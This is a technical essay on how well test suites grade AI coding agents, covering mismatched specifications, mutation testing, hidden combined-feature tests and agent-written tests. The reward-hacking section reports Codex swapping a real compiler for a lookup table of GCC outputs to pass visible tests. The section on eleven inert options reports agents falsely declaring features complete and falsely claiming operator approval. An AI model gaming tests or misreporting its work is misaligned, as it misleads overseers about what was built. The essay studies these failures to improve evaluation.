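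The Qwen team therefore built a quality judge, an agent that explores the repository, runs commands and reads the tests. It decides whether the instructions are clear enough to solve the task and whether the tests match them. Matching was harder to judge than clarity. On tasks that people had labelled, 76% of the best version's positive verdicts on matching were correct (precision), and it found 87% of the truly positive cases (recall). For clarity, the figures were 100% and 83%. If a positive verdict means that the tests match the instructions, about a quarter of the tasks the judge approves still have a mismatch.

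Even this imperfect filter helped. A Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning on the filtered tasks did better on SWE-Bench Pro and the multilingual version of SWE-bench than one trained without the filter, and about equally well on SWE-bench Verified.

*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), from researchers at Zhejiang University, gives more precise figures for training by imitation. The researchers collected 2,309 successful attempts at 5,000 automatically built tasks. A model trained to imitate all of these attempts solved 54.4% of SWE-bench Verified. A filter called ExLabel then removed the tasks it classified as unclear or badly tested, and a model trained on the remaining 1,087 attempts solved 66.2%. A cruder filter, which prompted a language model to judge the tasks, led to a score of 51.0%, worse than with no filter, so discarding tasks helps only if the filter removes the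 right ones.

ExLabel discarded 3,276 of the 5,000 tasks, including some good ones. In the researchers' evaluation, it wrongly rejected 6% to 30% of the tasks with adequate tests, depending on the language model and the programming languages. That loss is acceptable for a training set with thousands of tasks to spare. Someone with a single library system to grade can't discard the task and has to repair it.

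### Repairs and their costs

The simplest repair is to test only through the external interface, meaning the commands, web requests and files through which users and other programs reach the software. The tests then can't depend on the name of an internal function. The instructions have to define that interface exactly, for example like this:

```
GET /borrowers/{id}/balance
  paid staff: 200  {"balance_cents": 40}
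  volunteers: 403
```

The numbers 200 and 403 are the standard web codes for success and refusal. A test that reads `balance_cents` gives the same result whether the program displays "€0.40" or "40 cents". The line about volunteers makes clear who counts as staff. *Specification-Driven Development Benchmark* (2026) uses this arrangement for web services. The agent receives a description of the functions and a full definition of the requests and responses, but doesn't see the tests. Such tests can't check requirements about the program's architecture, which the benchmark excludes, and some faults deep inside a program are hard to trigger from outside.

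Defining an interface takes work and fixes design decisions that the customer might have preferred to leave to the agent. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long tasks, warns that fully hidden tests may require over-specific instructions for tasks of this length, so it gives the agent some visible tests in most tasks. Stating the interface also doesn't solve every problem. SWE-Bench Pro supplies the expected names and signatures, but Aggarwal and Hu's judges still flagged a third of its tasks.

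Loosening the tests is often less work than lengthening the instructions, but it can make a test that failed correct programs pass incorrect ones. One of Aggarwal and Hu's repairs changed a test that required a particular file path so that it accepted any absolute path containing the word "pylint", including wrong ones. Anyone who loosens a test should therefore run it against some incorrect programs as well as the correct one.

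Another repair is to derive the instructions and the tests from the same document, as in the benchmark Multi-step SWE, or to write one from the other. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) shows how hard this is even when the writer can see the tests. Its benchmark has 280 chains, each with 20 consecutive requests that rebuild part of a real project. A language model wrote the instructions for each request directly from the developers' tests and was told to describe exactly what the tests check. Three other models then compared the instructions with the tests. All three accepted 74.6% of the instructions on the first comparison. For the remaining 1,699, they listed 8,539 missing points, or about five per request. A person who writes instructions for a customer and hands the tests to a colleague will probably leave out more.

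Complete instructions are also long. Those for one chain in Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark run to about 12,000 words for some 8,000 changed lines of code. And when people write instructions from tests, they can remove a mismatch without improving the software. If the tests search only by title, instructions that mention only titles will match them, but the library still won't get its author search. It is safer to write both the tests and the instructions from a shared document that describes what the customer wants, although a mistake in that document will then appear in both, and comparing them won't reveal it.

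For this reason, a person or model that hasn't seen the tests should also attempt the task from the instructions alone. If that attempt passes, the instructions contained enough information, unless the person or model remembered the original code. A failure is harder to interpret, because the task may be either faulty or just hard. Cuadron and Gupta had Claude Opus 4.8 try each of 14,921 draft requests eight times, then gave the ones it never solved to GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models solved 64% between them. The rest needed other checks, and one in five requests in the finished benchmark had never been solved in a blind attempt. Later models passed these only 0.9 to 3.6 percentage points less often than the others, so most of them were probably fair after the rewriting.

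On SWE-bench tasks, an expert review without any attempt at a solution takes about an hour and costs about $100, according to *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*. A blind attempt at a project of several weeks could take a person that long. A team can shorten this by having the second person build only one part, or read the instructions and write down the output they would expect for each test input. Wherever their answer differs from the test's expected output, the team has to decide whether to change the instructions or the test. This shorter check finds many of the unstated details in a fraction of the time, but it doesn't show that the whole project is feasible.

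*GameEngineBench* (2026), a benchmark for networked games, shows that such care can work well. Its developers linked 1,032 of the 1,114 tests to the requirements they check, and revised both tests and instructions after studying failures in trial runs. Two experts then reviewed 195 graded submissions and upheld every verdict. However, the trial runs used the same eleven agent configurations that the benchmark later compared, so an agent that reads the instructions differently from those eleven might still encounter a mismatch between the tests and the instructions.

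### Why mismatch compounds

A fault rate that is tolerable for small tasks can make the grade for a large project meaningless. Suppose the tests for 2% of the requirements depend on an unstated detail, and an agent guesses the detail correctly half the time. An otherwise correct program then has, on average, a 1% chance of failing the tests for each requirement. If the program must pass every test, the chances multiply as they did in Dijkstra's calculation, so it has a 37% chance of passing with 100 requirements and a 0.7% chance with 500. In a set of 500 separate tasks with one requirement each, the same mismatches would lower a perfect agent's score by about one percentage point.

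Requirements also affect each other. The library may want to stop fining children and to double the fine for a late book that somebody has reserved. These two rules don't make clear what to charge a child who returns a reserved book late. A hundred requirements form 4,950 pairs, and although most pairs don't interact, nobody writes instructions for all those that do. The test author has to choose an answer for such a case, perhaps without realizing it.

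Later tests can then depend on choices made early in the project. Cuadron and Gupta removed 14 chains from their benchmark after finding tests that a model passed when it built on the developers' earlier code but failed when it built on its own. Those tests depended on details of the developers' code that were never in the instructions. A reviewer checking one request at a time would easily miss this, because each request looks complete when it builds on the developers' code.

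Requirements also change during a long project. By the end of the chains, the developers' later changes had made 24.5% of the earlier tests for new behaviour obsolete. Cuadron and Gupta could identify these tests by running them on the developers' later code, and they excluded them from grading. A new system has no later code to check against, so a person has to review the old tests whenever a requirement changes.

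Writing general rules early can slow this growth. A rule that every amount of money is a whole number of cents settles the format for every test that involves a fine, a fee or a refund. A rule that exemptions always override surcharges settles the case of the child with the reserved book, and many others that nobody has thought of yet.

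## Measure what the suite leaves untested

Tests can match the instructions exactly and still check only a small part of them. Suppose the library decides to double the fine for a late book that another borrower has reserved, and keeps the limit of 10 euros for every book. An agent writes this function:

```python
def fine(days_late, reserved):
    if days_late <= 3:
        return 0
    cents = min(20 * (days_late - 3), 1000)
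    if reserved:
        cents = cents * 2
    return cents
```

The grader has three tests for it:

```python
assert fine(2, False) == 0
assert fine(5, False) == 40
assert fine(5, True) == 80
```

All three tests pass, and together they run every line of the function. But the function applies the limit before doubling the fine, so the fine for a reserved book returned 60 days late is 20 euros instead of 10.

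### Covered code can still be wrong

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that run when the tests run. The first and third tests alone bring it to 100%, although neither includes a late book that nobody has reserved. Branch coverage also requires every condition to come out both true and false at least once, so `if reserved` needs the second test too. With all three tests, line and branch coverage are both 100%, but the bug is still there because the tests never run the faulty lines with an input for which they give a wrong answer.

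A line counts as covered even if no test checks what it does. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 write new versions of ten standard Linux programs. Its version of `less`, which displays text files, accepted eleven options but ignored them. The program still passed 1,217 of its 1,221 tests, because some tests only checked that it accepted an option.

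Low coverage is a useful warning, since no test can find a bug in code that never runs, but high coverage is much weaker evidence that the tests will catch bugs. In *SpecEngineeringBench* (Zhang, 2026), tests written by seven leading agents ran 80% of the changed code but had a fail-to-pass rate of only 26%, so they usually ran the code without exposing its faults.

Even an exceptional test suite leaves bugs. *How SQLite Is Tested* reports that SQLite, a widely used database, has 590 times as much test code as program code and 100% branch coverage of its core. Although its developers had long concentrated on full coverage, a new kind of random testing that appeared in 2014 found many problems, including crashes and a few wrong answers. The developers still consider full coverage extremely effective, mainly because it lets them change one part of the code without breaking another, but they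 doubt it would be worth the effort for a typical application.

### Break the program on purpose

Mutation testing measures whether the tests would notice a fault. It works like this:

1. Run the suite on the program and confirm that every test passes.
2. Make a copy of the program with one small change, such as a plus sign in place of a minus sign. This copy is a mutant.
3. Run the suite on the mutant. If any test fails, the suite has detected it. If every test passes, the mutant has survived.
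4. Repeat with a fresh copy for each change, then divide the number of detected mutants by the number of mutants that are really broken. The result is the mutation score.

Here are nine mutants of the `fine` function and the verdict of the three tests on each:

| Change | Effect | Detected? |
|---|---|---|
| `<= 3` becomes `< 3` | None | No |
| `<= 3` becomes `<= 4` | A book four days late costs nothing | No |
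| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | One cent during the grace period | Yes |
| `20` becomes `21` | 21 cents a day | Yes |
| `- 3` becomes `+ 3` | Six days too many | Yes |
| `min` becomes `max` | Every fine is at least 10 euros | Yes |
| `1000` becomes `2000` | The limit is twice as high | No |
| `if reserved` becomes `if not reserved` | The wrong borrowers pay double | Yes |
| `* 2` becomes `* 3` | Reserved books cost triple | Yes |

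The first mutant is still correct. At exactly three days it no longer returns zero early, but the formula that follows gives zero anyway, so no test could detect the change. The suite detects six of the other eight mutants, all of which are broken, so its mutation score is 75%.

Harmless mutants are a nuisance in large programs because somebody has to recognise them. SQLite's developers use a script that changes each branch instruction in the compiled program so that it always jumps or never does, and then checks that the tests fail. One such change makes a function used to look up table names always return zero. The database still finds the right table, but more slowly. The developers mark such branches with comments so that the script skips them.

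Computing time is another problem. If a suite takes ten minutes, running it on 50,000 mutants would take one machine almost a year. A random sample of 400 takes less than three days and estimates the score to within about five percentage points.

The two broken survivors in the table show that the suite needs a test for a book four days late and one for a fine that reaches the limit. Adding `fine(4, False) == 20` and `fine(60, False) == 1000` raises the mutation score to 100%, but the tests still miss the original bug because none of them combines a reserved book with a long delay. Mutation testing checks whether tests fail when the existing code is changed, so it can't reveal that the code was wrong from the beginning or that a feature is missing.

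### What a pass is worth

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) looked for wrong solutions that SWE-bench's tests had accepted. The researchers had GPT-4o write additional tests and ran them on both the developers' fix and the agents' passing solutions. Whenever a solution behaved differently from the fix, two of the researchers checked whether the original tests had been too weak.

In one task, a function had to fit a curve to data with missing values. In the original test, both columns were missing values in the same rows. An agent's solution removed missing values from each column separately, so if only one column had any, the columns ended up with different lengths and the function stopped with an error.

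Yu and colleagues found 345 wrong solutions that SWE-bench had counted as passes, including 176 in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks, and the other 169 in SWE-bench Verified. Weak tests were one cause. Another was the program that reads the test results, which sometimes mistook a line of description for the name of a test, so a grader's own code needs tests as well. Repairing the program exposed 64 of the wrong passes in Lite and 79 in Verified, some of which the new tests also caught.

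UTBoost found weak tests in only 36 tasks, but it could examine only tasks that an agent had already solved, and it relied on GPT-4o to produce the right test. Its successor, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), first added tests for code around each fix that no test ran. It then had a language model write incorrect mutants of the developers' fix that passed the existing tests, and generated further tests to reject them. This strengthened the tests for half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 passing solutions from the 30 leading agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

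Some of these rejections may be false fails. In a Django task, the developers' fix converts the database password to text, and the new test, which supplies a number as the password, rejects 25 solutions that had passed. The request, as the paper summarises it, is to change how Django starts the database client. It doesn't mention numeric passwords, so a strict reader could call this an unstated requirement. The problem is probably limited, because SWE-ABS used a model to find and loosen tests that depended on details of the developers' fix.

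If the new verdicts are right and the original tests rejected no correct work, 37.8% of the top agent's solutions were wrong. The original tests accepted wrong solutions to 16.6% of the tasks, which is about 44% of that agent's wrong solutions. A strong agent presumably makes plausible mistakes, which are the hardest for tests to catch.

The value of a pass also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose 20 of 100 attempts are right, and the suite accepts all of these and 10% of the 80 wrong ones. Then 28 attempts pass and 20 of them are right, or about 71%. In general, if *p* is the share of attempts that are right, and *f* and *r* are the rates of false passes and false fails as before, the share of passes that are right is

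*p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

A harder project needs a better suite for a pass to be equally trustworthy. On a project of several weeks, *p* may be much lower than 20%. If only 2 of 100 attempts are right, the same suite passes those 2 and about 10 wrong ones, so only 17% of the passes are right. For 95% of them to be right, the suite could accept no more than about one in 930 wrong attempts.

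Given enough passing attempts, an expert can estimate the share that are wrong by examining a random sample. If all of 30 sampled passes are right, the share of wrong ones is below about 10%, by the rule that Regehr's 200,000 error-free programs illustrated. This review takes a few days for small fixes but may cost too much for finished systems of 50,000 lines, where planted faults are the more practical measure.

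### Features multiply faster than tests

The bug in the `fine` function involves a pair of features, since reservations work for short delays and the limit works for ordinary books. Among *n* features there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. A program with 40 features has 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, and a program with 80 has 3,160 pairs and 82,160 groups of three. People mostly write tests one feature at a time, so a program with twice as many features tends to get about twice as many tests.

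*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures the consequences with 30 tasks in which an agent writes a complete program from a specification. The smallest is a JSON parser, with a reference implementation of about 1,500 lines, and the largest is an operating system kernel, with about 110,000. The visible tests check features one at a time, while the hidden tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that a query can join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups, and a hidden test would do all three in one query. The specification says that people will use the features together, and the reference implementation passes every test.

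The benchmark's measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

Δ = *s*(visible) − *s*(hidden)

A program that passes all the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones has a gap of 65 percentage points. In most settings, agents passed nearly all the visible tests, so almost all the differences between agents appeared in the hidden tests.

The gap grew with program size. Its 90th percentile, which only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. Size is still a rough guide, accounting for about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some small programs have features that are hard to combine, and some large ones divide neatly into separate parts.

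The design of the benchmark probably explains some of the trend:

| Lines in the reference implementation | Tasks | Average lines | Average visible tests | Average hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 102 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 80 |
| About 25,000 and above | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 99 |

The largest programs have about nine times as much code as the smallest but almost the same number of visible tests. There is one visible test for about every 96 lines in the small programs and one for about every 840 in the large ones. The trend therefore shows what happens when the number of tests doesn't grow with the code. A customer who added tests in proportion to the code might see a smaller rise. Individual results can also be unreliable. One database task has only 11 hidden tests, so each is worth nine percentage points.

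Longer searches did not reliably close the gap. The agents revised their programs many times, but often got one visible test after another to pass without improving the structure that the features shared.

### Reward hacking or unfinished work

Zhao and colleagues call Δ the "reward hacking gap". The name clearly fits one case, a C compiler task in which OpenAI's agent Codex used GCC to work out the right output for every visible test. Codex stored these outputs in a 2,900-line table and produced a program that looked them up instead of compiling. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept whichever version did better on the visible tests, so the table replaced the real compiler.

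Such cases were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces couldn't work together. In a typical database, the code for grouping rows didn't recognise columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues write that the agent wasn't deliberately exploiting the tests in these cases. A human programmer who had run out of time might well hand in something similar, and would also do better on simple tests than on complicated ones.

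Another result suggests that a gap can appear without exploitation. Zhao and colleagues ran their tests on the C compiler from Carlini's project. The agents that wrote it had not worked on this benchmark, but they had used GCC's torture tests, which supplied 150 of the 299 hidden tests. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all of the gap came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, such as one that calls a two-argument function with three arguments. The torture tests check only that valid programs work. The compiler passes all of them, which means it passed only about 66% of the other hidden tests.

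Agents also stop too early when the only tests they have are their own. *FeatureArc* (2026) is a benchmark of features that change over several stages. When a stage ended with the agent's own tests passing, the code also passed the hidden tests only 52.7% of the time. Passing its own tests doesn't raise an agent's score, so these failures look like mistakes the agent didn't notice.

Visible tests can change what an agent builds. *Building to the Test* (2026) compares how agents respond to a request for a software library with and without access to the grading tests. Agents without the tests left the library incomplete, whereas agents with access put the tested behaviour directly into a throwaway demonstration program and left the library unused or missing. Lack of time doesn't fully explain this, because the agents put their effort into something the customer hadn't requested.

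The gap therefore seems to come mostly from unfinished integration and occasionally, where it is largest, from exploits such as lookup tables. Both are reward hacking by a broad definition, since the agent scores well without doing the whole job. Exploits call for a better-protected grader, but unfinished integration calls for visible tests that combine features, or for a more capable agent.

Zhao and colleagues tried adding such tests. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. The researchers suggest that the new tests help an agent that can combine the features but had no reason to, and may do harm if the combination is too difficult for the agent.

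Stronger models had smaller gaps, but no model's gap was zero. The comparison used MMLU, a general knowledge test, as a rough measure of strength. The models date from early 2026 or before, and nobody seems to have published results for newer ones on the same tasks. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reported that deliberate exploits have become rarer in the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which gamed 0.8% to 4.1% of runs in a test by the security company Gray Swan.

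Unfinished work seems to be a more persistent problem. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents had to build other agents for 25 assignments, and the agents they built failed on requirements that the visible examples left out. Providing more examples changed the scores, but the hidden results stayed low. Cuadron and Gupta report that GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 did only 4 to 5 points better on a request when they could see the tests for earlier requests, partly because those tests revealed names that the new request relied on.

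### Reach more behaviour with each test

A test that runs through ten features in one scenario touches 45 pairs of features, so a few dozen such tests could touch all 780 pairs in a program with 40 features. This is a good reason to include long end-to-end scenarios in the hidden tests. But a test can touch a pair and still miss a mistake in how the two features interact. The mistake in the `fine` function appears only if a reserved book is more than 28 days late, so a scenario with a two-week delay would miss it.

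Property-based tests deal with this by trying many values. The author states a rule that must hold for every input, and a testing library generates inputs that try to break it. In Python, with the library Hypothesis, the rule about the limit looks like this:

```python
@given(integers(0, 3650), booleans())
def test_fine_stays_within_limit(days_late, reserved):
    assert 0 <= fine(days_late, reserved) <= 1000
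```

If the inputs were spread evenly, almost half of them would expose the bug. The test author doesn't have to calculate any fines or suspect that reservations are the problem. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) lists several kinds of rule that apply to most software. One is the round trip, in which exporting the library's catalogue and importing it again should change nothing. Another is that repeating an action should have no further effect, so scanning a returned book twice must not charge two fines.

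Rules can also cover failures that are hard to produce on purpose. SQLite's developers simulate crashes at successive points during an update, damage the file as a power cut might, and then open the database. It must contain either the whole change or none of it. The same rule would require the library system to record either all of a return or none of it if the power failed halfway through.

A rule such as "the result never exceeds the limit" is usually weak on its own, because a function that always returns zero satisfies it. The suite still needs tests that check for exact answers.

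Differential tests supply exact answers by running two programs on the same inputs and comparing the results, as Regehr did with Csmith. SQLite's developers run 7.2 million queries on their own database and four others. For a new version of an old system, Osmani recommends random inputs or a sample of real use. The comparison should ignore irrelevant differences such as spacing, and the team should keep a list of approved changes and add to it carefully. The library's old system never doubled fines for reserved books, so every such fine will differ in the new system. If the team approves all of these differences together, it also approves the 20-euro fine.

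Developers can sometimes test a program by comparing it with itself. SQLite's developers run a whole suite with the database's speed optimisations switched on and again with them off, and nearly all the answers must be the same. Developers of new software could similarly check one important calculation against a slow, simple version of it.

Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of random or damaged inputs. A modern fuzzer tracks which code each input runs, keeps the inputs that reach something new, and alters them further. SQLite's developers use one that changes queries and database files together and tries hundreds of millions of cases a day. Most fuzzers can't check whether an output is correct, so they look for crashes, hangs and similar faults, and would miss an error like the 20-euro fine.

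Shafique and colleagues fuzzed their ten AI-written programs and the established versions. The AI-written programs were typically as reliable and often more so, with fewer memory errors but more hangs. This is encouraging, but fuzzing can't show whether a program has all its features.

Their version of `make`, a tool that follows a written recipe to build other software, passed all the tests that the agents had derived from its manual. It also went through more than 20 rounds of review by other agents, but at first it could build little more than a simple C program. The researchers then used it to build the Linux kernel in three configurations and 17 other packages, including PostgreSQL and the video tool FFmpeg. The builds exposed several missing or incomplete features, which took about another week to add or fix.

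Real projects work well as tests because their developers combined `make`'s features for their own purposes, without thinking about what a test author would check. For the library, the nearest equivalent is to replay a busy month of loans, returns, reservations and renewals from the old system and compare every borrower's final balance. The cause of a failure in such a large test is hard to identify, as Carlini found with the Linux kernel, so the small tests are still needed to locate the fault.

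## When the agent writes the tests itself

The library can replay a busy month because its old system recorded one, but new software often has no tests until the agent building it writes some. If the agent misreads the specification, its code and tests may share the error, so the tests won't catch it. Even if the agent reads the specification correctly, it may choose tests that are too weak to reveal a fault.

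### A wrong test and a weak test

Suppose an agent takes the library's three days of grace to mean that anyone who misses them pays for every late day, including the first three:

```python
def fine(days_late):
    if days_late <= 3:
        return 0
    return min(20 * days_late, 1000)

def test_fine_after_grace_period():
    assert fine(5) == 100
```

The test passes, although the right fine is 40 cents. More tests by the same agent won't catch the error. For a book ten days late, the agent will expect a fine of 2 euros, and the program will charge that amount. With enough such tests, the suite could even reach a perfect mutation score.

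The library also wants its list of overdue books to begin with the longest delay. This time the agent understands the request but forgets that Python sorts from smallest to largest:

```python
def longest_first(delays):
    return sorted(delays)

def test_longest_first():
    assert longest_first([12, 12]) == [12, 12]
```

The expected result is correct, and a correct program would pass too. But two equal delays look the same in either order, so the test can't detect that the list is reversed. Delays of 5 and 12 days would have exposed the mistake.

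Researchers can measure wrong expectations and weak tests separately by running the agent's tests on both correct and broken programs. A test with a wrong expectation fails on a correct program, while a weak test still passes on a broken one.

### Suites that miss half the faults

For *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) produced specifications for 165 open-source command-line programs with a median length of about 7,000 lines. They took the programs and their tests from another benchmark, ProgramBench, and had GPT-5.6 Sol draft each specification to describe every behaviour the tests check. Agents then wrote trial programs and trial tests from each draft, and an agent corrected the draft whenever it caused a failure. This continued until the specification caused fewer than 5% of the trial-test failures. The finished specifications have a median length of about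 5,600 words.

The broken programs are mutants. An agent made each one by altering the original program to violate a single requirement and otherwise work as before, which takes more care than changing a plus sign to a minus. Each original program has 74 mutants on average. The median reference suite has 679 tests, and 73% of the mutants fail exactly one test in their program's suite.

The agents under evaluation received only the specification and had up to six hours to write a complete test suite. Validity is the share of their tests that the original program passes, and the mutation score counts only detections by valid tests. In a separate exercise, the same agents wrote the program from the specification, and the researchers ran the reference suite on the result.

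| Model | Valid tests | Mutation score | Reference tests passed by the agent's own programs | Cost per suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% | $2.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 86.2% | $1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% | $0.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | 66.8% | $0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | 65.4% | $0.03 |

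Even the best suites missed 44.5% of the faults, although nearly all their tests were valid. Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents "can build software they cannot verify".

That claim is a little too strong, because the two scores measure different things. A program that passes 92.7% of 679 tests still fails about 50 of them, so the agents don't build these programs perfectly either. The mutants are also hard to catch by design. A random half of the reference suite would catch half of the mutants that fail a single test and at least three quarters of the others, or about 57% overall. Ordinary bugs often affect several behaviours, so they would be easier to catch. The researchers also chose faults that the reference suite detects, which gives that suite an advantage no agent could have.

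Still, Claude Opus 5's tests did no better than a random half of the reference tests, even though it wrote only 8.9% fewer tests than the reference suites contain. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 80% fewer. Raising Sol's effort from low to extra high increased its score from 31.3% to 46.5% and its cost per suite from $0.45 to $2.40. Scores tended to fall as specifications got longer, clearly for Sol (a correlation of −0.42 between the number of sections and the mutation score) and slightly for Claude Opus 5 (−0.16).

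The missed faults look much like the upside-down list. One of the programs, ast-grep, searches source code. Its specification lets the user name several files, but one mutant reads only the first. Claude Opus 5 tested with two files and caught the fault, while Sol tested with one and missed it. Both models missed a second ast-grep mutant, which produces a completion script for the wrong command shell. Claude Opus 5 requested a completion script, but its test checked only that the script was long and mentioned the right commands.

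An agent might write overly cautious tests because it isn't sure what the program should do. To check this, the researchers also gave Sol the original program, so that it could try any input and see the right output. Sol's share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score hardly changed, from 37.7% to 38.1%. An agent can use the original to see what happens with two files only if it thinks to try two files. On this benchmark, then, nearly all the missed faults are due to weak tests, and very few to misunderstanding what the program should do.

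Misreadings are probably more common elsewhere, because few customers write specifications this good. For 30 programs with extensive official documentation, Egashira and colleagues gave Sol that documentation instead of their own text. The share of valid tests fell from 86.7% to 75.4%, and the mutation score from 25.5% to 4.0%. Part of the drop comes from undocumented behaviours, but unclear or missing details also caused three times as many failures per test as with the researchers' text. Instructions for a new library system would probably resemble the official documentation more than the researchers' text, which they had derived from tests and corrected repeatedly.

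### Errors that pass from code to tests

A misreading is also more likely to reach the tests if the agent writes the code first. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) studied five smaller models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, which wrote ten solutions to each of many short Python exercises. The researchers kept only solutions that ran normally but gave some wrong answers, and chose the least obvious fault for each exercise. The models then wrote tests, either from the exercise alone or after the faulty code.

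Tests written from the exercise alone exposed 25% of the faults, compared with 14% for tests that followed the faulty code. Asking the models to reason step by step made no difference. Konstantinou and colleagues explain that a language model bases each new word on all the text before it, so a mistake in the code becomes part of the evidence about what the code should do.

Both rates are low partly because the researchers selected faults that are hard to find. Even so, the models missed three quarters of the faults when they hadn't seen the code. They may have misread the exercise a second time in the same way or written weak tests, and the detection rates don't show which.

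### Eleven options that did nothing

Shafique and colleagues took precautions against both problems when their agents rewrote the ten Linux programs. Agents turned each program's manual into a checklist of behaviours and wrote tests for every item before there was any code. A person ruled on unclear points in the manual. Once the code passed its tests, a fresh agent that hadn't written the code audited the program against the manual.

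Even so, neither the tests nor four audits revealed the eleven `less` options that did nothing. The agents had read the manual correctly for at least some of these options. Their design stated that several needed a mechanism for incremental scrolling, but no agent wrote it.

The agents' progress reports made such gaps harder to see. Agents declared features complete when they had written only part of them, and sometimes falsely claimed that the operator had agreed to leave a feature out. The audits also missed real faults and reported false ones. In the text search program `grep`, four audits, the agents' tests and the original project's tests all failed to detect a missing option. Another audit of `grep` wrongly flagged behaviour that the manual explicitly allows. An agent changed that behaviour, and the change was reversed after the next audit.

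Unclear requirements also caused trouble. The manual, the original project's tests and the original program sometimes disagreed, and agents found many gaps in the manual only when they were writing code for features that affect each other. The agents weren't allowed to run the original program, so the operator ran it for them and settled these questions. A new system has no original to consult, so the customer would have to answer such questions throughout the project.

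### Agents' tests beside human ones

Human programmers write weak tests too, and there is little good evidence on whether agents do worse. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai et al., 2026) used a script to compare about 180,000 test files from agents' pull requests with 25,000 from people's. Of the checks the script could classify, 85.4% of the agents' and 88.1% of the people's were strong, for example because they compared a result with an exact value. Agents tried about twice as many kinds of awkward input, such as zero or an empty list. They also used files and random values more often, which can make tests flaky.

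These figures deserve little weight. The script didn't recognise the plain `assert` statements that many Python programmers use, and it found checks it could classify in only 7% of the human files and 16% of the agents' files. It also couldn't check whether the expected values were right.

*Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) compares generated tests that use test doubles with reference tests, and its results fit better with the missing effects in `less`. In coding agents' tests that ran, 67% of the shortcomings in Java and 82% in Python concerned the checks on how the program used the double. Missing checks alone made up more than 44%. For a library system, such a test might replace the email server with a double, run the reminder program, and never check that the program sent a reminder.

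Agents also write tests for their own use while working, and it isn't clear how much these tests help them. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. When asked to write tests, GPT-5.2 solved 359 of the 500 tasks, as many as before, though 27 tasks went from failure to success and 27 from success to failure. When asked not to write any, Kimi K2 Thinking read about half as much text and solved 13 fewer tasks, a difference that could be chance.

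Most of these files were not really test suites. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 statements per task that print a value and about five that check one, so it mainly used the files to see what the program was doing. The result is also weak evidence about new software, because every SWE-bench project comes with its developers' tests, which the agents could run regardless of their instructions about writing new ones.

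### Correct software with mediocre tests

The programmer Dan Luu published a more relevant experiment in 2026. Agents using GPT-5.6 Sol had to write a decoder for Zstd, a common format for compressed data, from its published standard. They didn't see the tests that would grade their code. One group received no advice about testing. The others received a short instruction such as "Use property-based testing", the name of a tool, or a longer guide. Luu ran each of the 30 versions of the prompt 80 times at each of two levels of effort.

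On average, 63% of the programs passed every hidden test at medium effort, for $3.50 each, and 77% did at extra high effort, for $5.50. The agents without advice did better than average. Luu examined what the others had done and found that most wrote their usual tests under a new name, or used the technique where it couldn't find much:

- Some data in Zstd has to be read in reverse order. Agents often got the direction wrong and then tested with data that is the same in both directions.
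- Zstd can split compressed data into four streams. Some agents tested this with four identical streams, so mixing them up made no difference.
- None of the agents asked for differential testing wrote two complete decoders to compare, and those that wrote a part twice tended to repeat the bug.
- Agents asked for fuzzing mostly sent random bytes, which the decoder rejected immediately. Only 10 of 160 generated inputs with a realistic structure, and half of those found real bugs.

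The ranking of the 30 prompts is much less reliable than these observations. With 80 runs and a success rate of 63%, chance can move a result by about 11 percentage points in either direction. Luu also warns against drawing strong conclusions from the ranking.

These runs show that agents can build correct software with mediocre tests of their own. A model that gets most of the code right the first time leaves few mistakes for its tests to catch. This was even clearer when Luu repeated the experiment with a newer model in *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra*. At medium effort, more than 99% of its programs passed every hidden test, for about $1 each. GPT-6 Astra also used the testing techniques better, and its fuzzing found nontrivial bugs. But almost every program was correct whatever the prompt, so the task could no longer show whether better testing made any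 difference.

Luu then turned to Pandoc, a program that converts documents between many formats. This was a much bigger task, and no version of the prompt led to a perfect score on the hidden tests, even after about 14 rounds of work. This time Luu also gave the agents one set of tests to work with and graded them on another, so the results show what an agent's own tests add to an existing suite.

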